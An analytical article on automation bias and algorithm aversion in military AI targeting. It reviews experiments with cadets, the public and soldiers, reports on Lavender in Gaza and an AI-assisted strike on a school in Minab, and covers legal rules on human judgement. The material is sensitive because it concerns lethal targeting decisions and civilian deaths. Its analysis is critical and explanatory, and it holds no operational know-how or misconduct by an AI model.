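The study's main finding concerns how often people changed their answer after advice from the AI, whether the advice was right or wrong. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI did so 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate amount and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, novices are slightly averse to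 AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge come closest to relying on it appropriately.

Someone who ignored all advice would never change an answer, so a low rate of changing answers doesn't prove good judgement. An appendix to the study has better evidence. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that went from wrong to right rather than right to wrong rose with knowledge of AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%. But only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both of the study's quiz questions about AI correctly, so very few were at the top of the scale.

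The task was also extremely hard for the public. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have produced 2.5. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to someone else's, so some of the apparent automation bias may have been a sensible response to not knowing the answer.

### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

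When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and members of the public followed it 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%). These figures are adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of and attitudes to AI, age and sex. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, which appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the half where the advice was right.

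The cadets did not catch all of the other 91.7% of errors, because some of their first answers would already have matched the wrong advice. The practice scores allow a rough estimate of how many errors they caught. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%. If their first answers were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, 100 rounds with wrong advice would go as follows.

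| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 77 | 52 |
| Changed to match the wrong advice | 8 | 18 |
| Final answer right (error detection rate) | 69 | 34 |

The practice rounds had no time limit, so the real detection rates were probably lower. On this estimate, 25 of the 35 points between the groups were there before anyone saw the advice, because the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The cadets also gave up fewer of their right answers, about one in ten compared with about one in three for the public.

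Kahn and colleagues report nearly equal rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. But these rates seem to include people who answered correctly, saw correct advice and had nothing to change. If the rates excluded these people, 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected about nine in ten useful corrections, since only about half of the rounds had correct advice. The figures therefore don't show how often either group rejected a correction.

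Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets match their trust to a system's record. That is a good habit if the record is accurate, but in the experiment the advice was right about half the time under either description, so the cadets were relying on a meaningless label. Neither group responded very differently to the AI and the human analyst, so the mistake the experiment measured may be following any adviser too readily, human or AI.

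West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and the paper suggests that this training helped, but it can't separate the effect of the training from other differences between the cadets and the public sample. The cadets were American volunteers, 72% of them men, and fewer than half of the 529 people invited took part. The public sample came from nine countries, was 43% male and had answered three years earlier. Knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for whether they were cadets. Horowitz himself said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now."

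Working officers may also find errors harder to catch because their systems are right more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies.

### A replica of an Israeli targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on intelligence from either the AI or human intelligence officers.

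Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people, especially if many civilians might die. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that this gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. According to a reader's summary below Schneier's article, the added detail was three pieces of source data for each strike. Men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, according to the same summary, although these traits have no bearing on whether a target is the right one.

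Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account mentions a recommendation that was objectively wrong. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, frames the question as whether people defer more to AI or to human intelligence. Such an experiment measures willingness to approve, which can increase without people getting better at spotting mistakes.

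Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them mistaken, and officers approve 50 of the 100 when they see no sources and 60 when they see sources. The increase could happen in two very different ways.

| | No sources | With sources, officers judge better | With sources, officers accept more of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations approved (of 80) | 40 | 56 | 48 |
| Mistaken recommendations approved (of 20) | 10 | 4 | 12 |
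| Total approved | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Error detection rate | 50% | 80% | 40% |

The total is the same in the last two columns, but officers in the last one approve three times as many mistaken strikes. According to the abstract, explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations", which would fit the more hopeful column. In experiments on lay people, however, explanations often made participants accept good and bad advice alike, which fits the last column better.

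For the same reason, the participants' reluctance may not have been algorithm aversion. An officer who hesitates before a strike that might kill many civilians could be right to do so. Participants did not defer more to AI than to the other source, but they may still have deferred too much to both.

Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. It still counts against the common assumption that soldiers automatically trust a machine more than a colleague.

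### Trainee officers who ignored the labels

In an Australian simulation, AI advice seems to have made no difference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to play a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or walked past the soldiers. The trainees aimed with a mouse and clicked to shoot, but the rules allowed them to shoot only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

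Some clips included labels imitating the output of vision AI, software that draws a box around an object and names it. Some of the labels were wrong. Every clip had a correct decision under the rules, so the researchers could measure accuracy. Correct labels did not significantly improve accuracy, and wrong labels did not significantly reduce it.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes, partly because the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer paper on the experiments by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

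The published estimates suggest that many confident people were wrong. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the estimates come from a standard logistic model, they imply that trainees watching the sharper version made the right decision about 93% of the time for the rifle but only 29% for the camera, which means they would have shot most of the people holding cameras. A correct label could have improved many of these decisions, but there is no sign that it did.

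With 81 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. The analysis also averaged the labels' effect across rifles and cameras, so it could have hidden a benefit that appeared only with cameras. Still, the result points to a risk in training, because people who learn to ignore a tool avoid its errors but also lose the benefit of what it gets right.

### Reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza

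In April 2024, Israeli intelligence officers described a very different attitude to AI in the war in Gaza. Their account, first published in the magazine +972 and summarised by Fortune (2024), concerns Lavender, a system that estimates how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of a militant's typical characteristics they had, and at one point its list contained as many as 37,000 people. Like the NSA's SKYNET, it looked for people who resembled known examples.

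The officers said the military knew Lavender was only 90% accurate, yet they spent seconds on each target, mostly confirming that it was a man. The 90% presumably refers to precision, the share of people on the list who were militants, because a system that misclassified a tenth of Gaza's roughly two million people would have produced a much longer list. If so, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed were not militants. Checking that a target was a man would remove women listed by mistake, but not men. The officers were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their claims.

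SpaceWar reports that one officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." An Israeli military spokesman replied that both an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target, and that commanders decide independently whether to attack.

Both statements could be true, since two people can approve a target and each take 20 seconds. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly compatible. It says they differ mainly on what happens after the machine's initial assessment, and whether anyone analyses and vets a target before passing it to the team that handles the strike.

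Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders required. If so, some wrong strikes may have resulted from the threshold commanders chose rather than from officers' failure to check. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Neither side has published how many of Lavender's errors the reviewers caught, which would show whether the review worked.

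Different conditions may explain the apparent contradiction between the *Black Box Warfare* results and the officers' accounts. The study's participants knew which intelligence came from a machine, so they could be more sceptical of it. Commanders may not always have known, since the NZ Herald reports that assessments for senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived. The participants were also free of the pressure that another officer described, from superiors who kept demanding more targets.

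### The Iran war and the school in Minab

The United States relied heavily on AI in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Its main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps identify targets. *The Washington Post* reported that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and used Maven with Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find and prioritise targets, according to The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*.

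That is one target every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer to check each one, because many work in parallel and planners may have chosen some targets long before the war. Kahn and colleagues report that in earlier exercises and operations with Maven, 20 people in one American corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. A smaller staff may also be less likely to notice that a target is wrong.

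On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review said the causes included flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

Ifeng's *Pentagon Investigators: A Series of US Errors Led to the Attack on an Iranian School* (2026), a Chinese report on the same findings, explains how the errors combined. American intelligence had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the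 operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in the intelligence.

If this account is right, people had caught the error seven years before the strike, but their correction never reached those who needed it. Central Command's staff then seem to have taken the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the information was sound. This is also a form of automation bias, but none of the experiments above tested for it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot test for it, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. An explanation of Maven's recommendation would probably not have helped unless it included the age of the underlying information.

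The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade showed that this kind of mistake can happen without AI. Also, the Minab evidence comes from officials speaking about an unpublished review. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators started work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. By late September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

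Critics at a hearing in Washington that month raised a broader concern that people may be unable to verify targets as fast as AI produces them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The USS Vincennes and the Patriot missiles

Distrusting a machine can be just as deadly. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The US Navy's investigation found that the system's data showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it descending.

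A Georgia Tech article (2026) on AI in the Iran war mentions the Vincennes in a passage about automation bias. According to Kahn, the crew made the opposite mistake, and would have saved the airliner if they had believed the machine.

Automation bias better describes two accidents in the 2003 Iraq war, in which American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame both human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated system misidentified the aircraft, and established practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings.

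A general warning not to trust machines might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would have made the Vincennes crew's mistake more likely. The crews needed a quick way to check individual outputs. On the Vincennes, this could have been a display showing whether the aircraft was climbing, which the crew had to work out by comparing successive altitude readings.

### What the rules on human judgement require

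Most official rules make a person responsible for the use of force but don't specify how closely that person must check the machine. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* reports that several Western militaries have similar standards, which call for "appropriate" or "context-dependent" human involvement but not strict human control of every action. Software that only recommends targets may fall outside rules written for weapons. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* instead cites the US Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, under which commanders make the final decisions on targets and acceptable risk.

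The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy says states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. A May 2025 draft from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible. Neither passage mentions algorithm aversion, the error that Kahn and colleagues see in the Vincennes case.

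These provisions set no minimum time for reviewing a target and don't require armed forces to measure how many wrong recommendations their officers reject. An officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds could therefore satisfy a rule that a person must approve it. Whether 20 seconds allows an "appropriate" level of judgement depends on the target and the other checks in place.

Shereshevsky is more worried that AI could lead armies to attack far more lawful targets, a problem that better checking would not solve. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have always left many targets alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. He imagines human analysts who identify 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. Even if the system identified every target correctly, an army that attacked them all would cause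 far more destruction.

He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have proposed stricter limits for strikes that rely on AI. For instance, the law could presume such a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that a high-value target is hard to define, and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.
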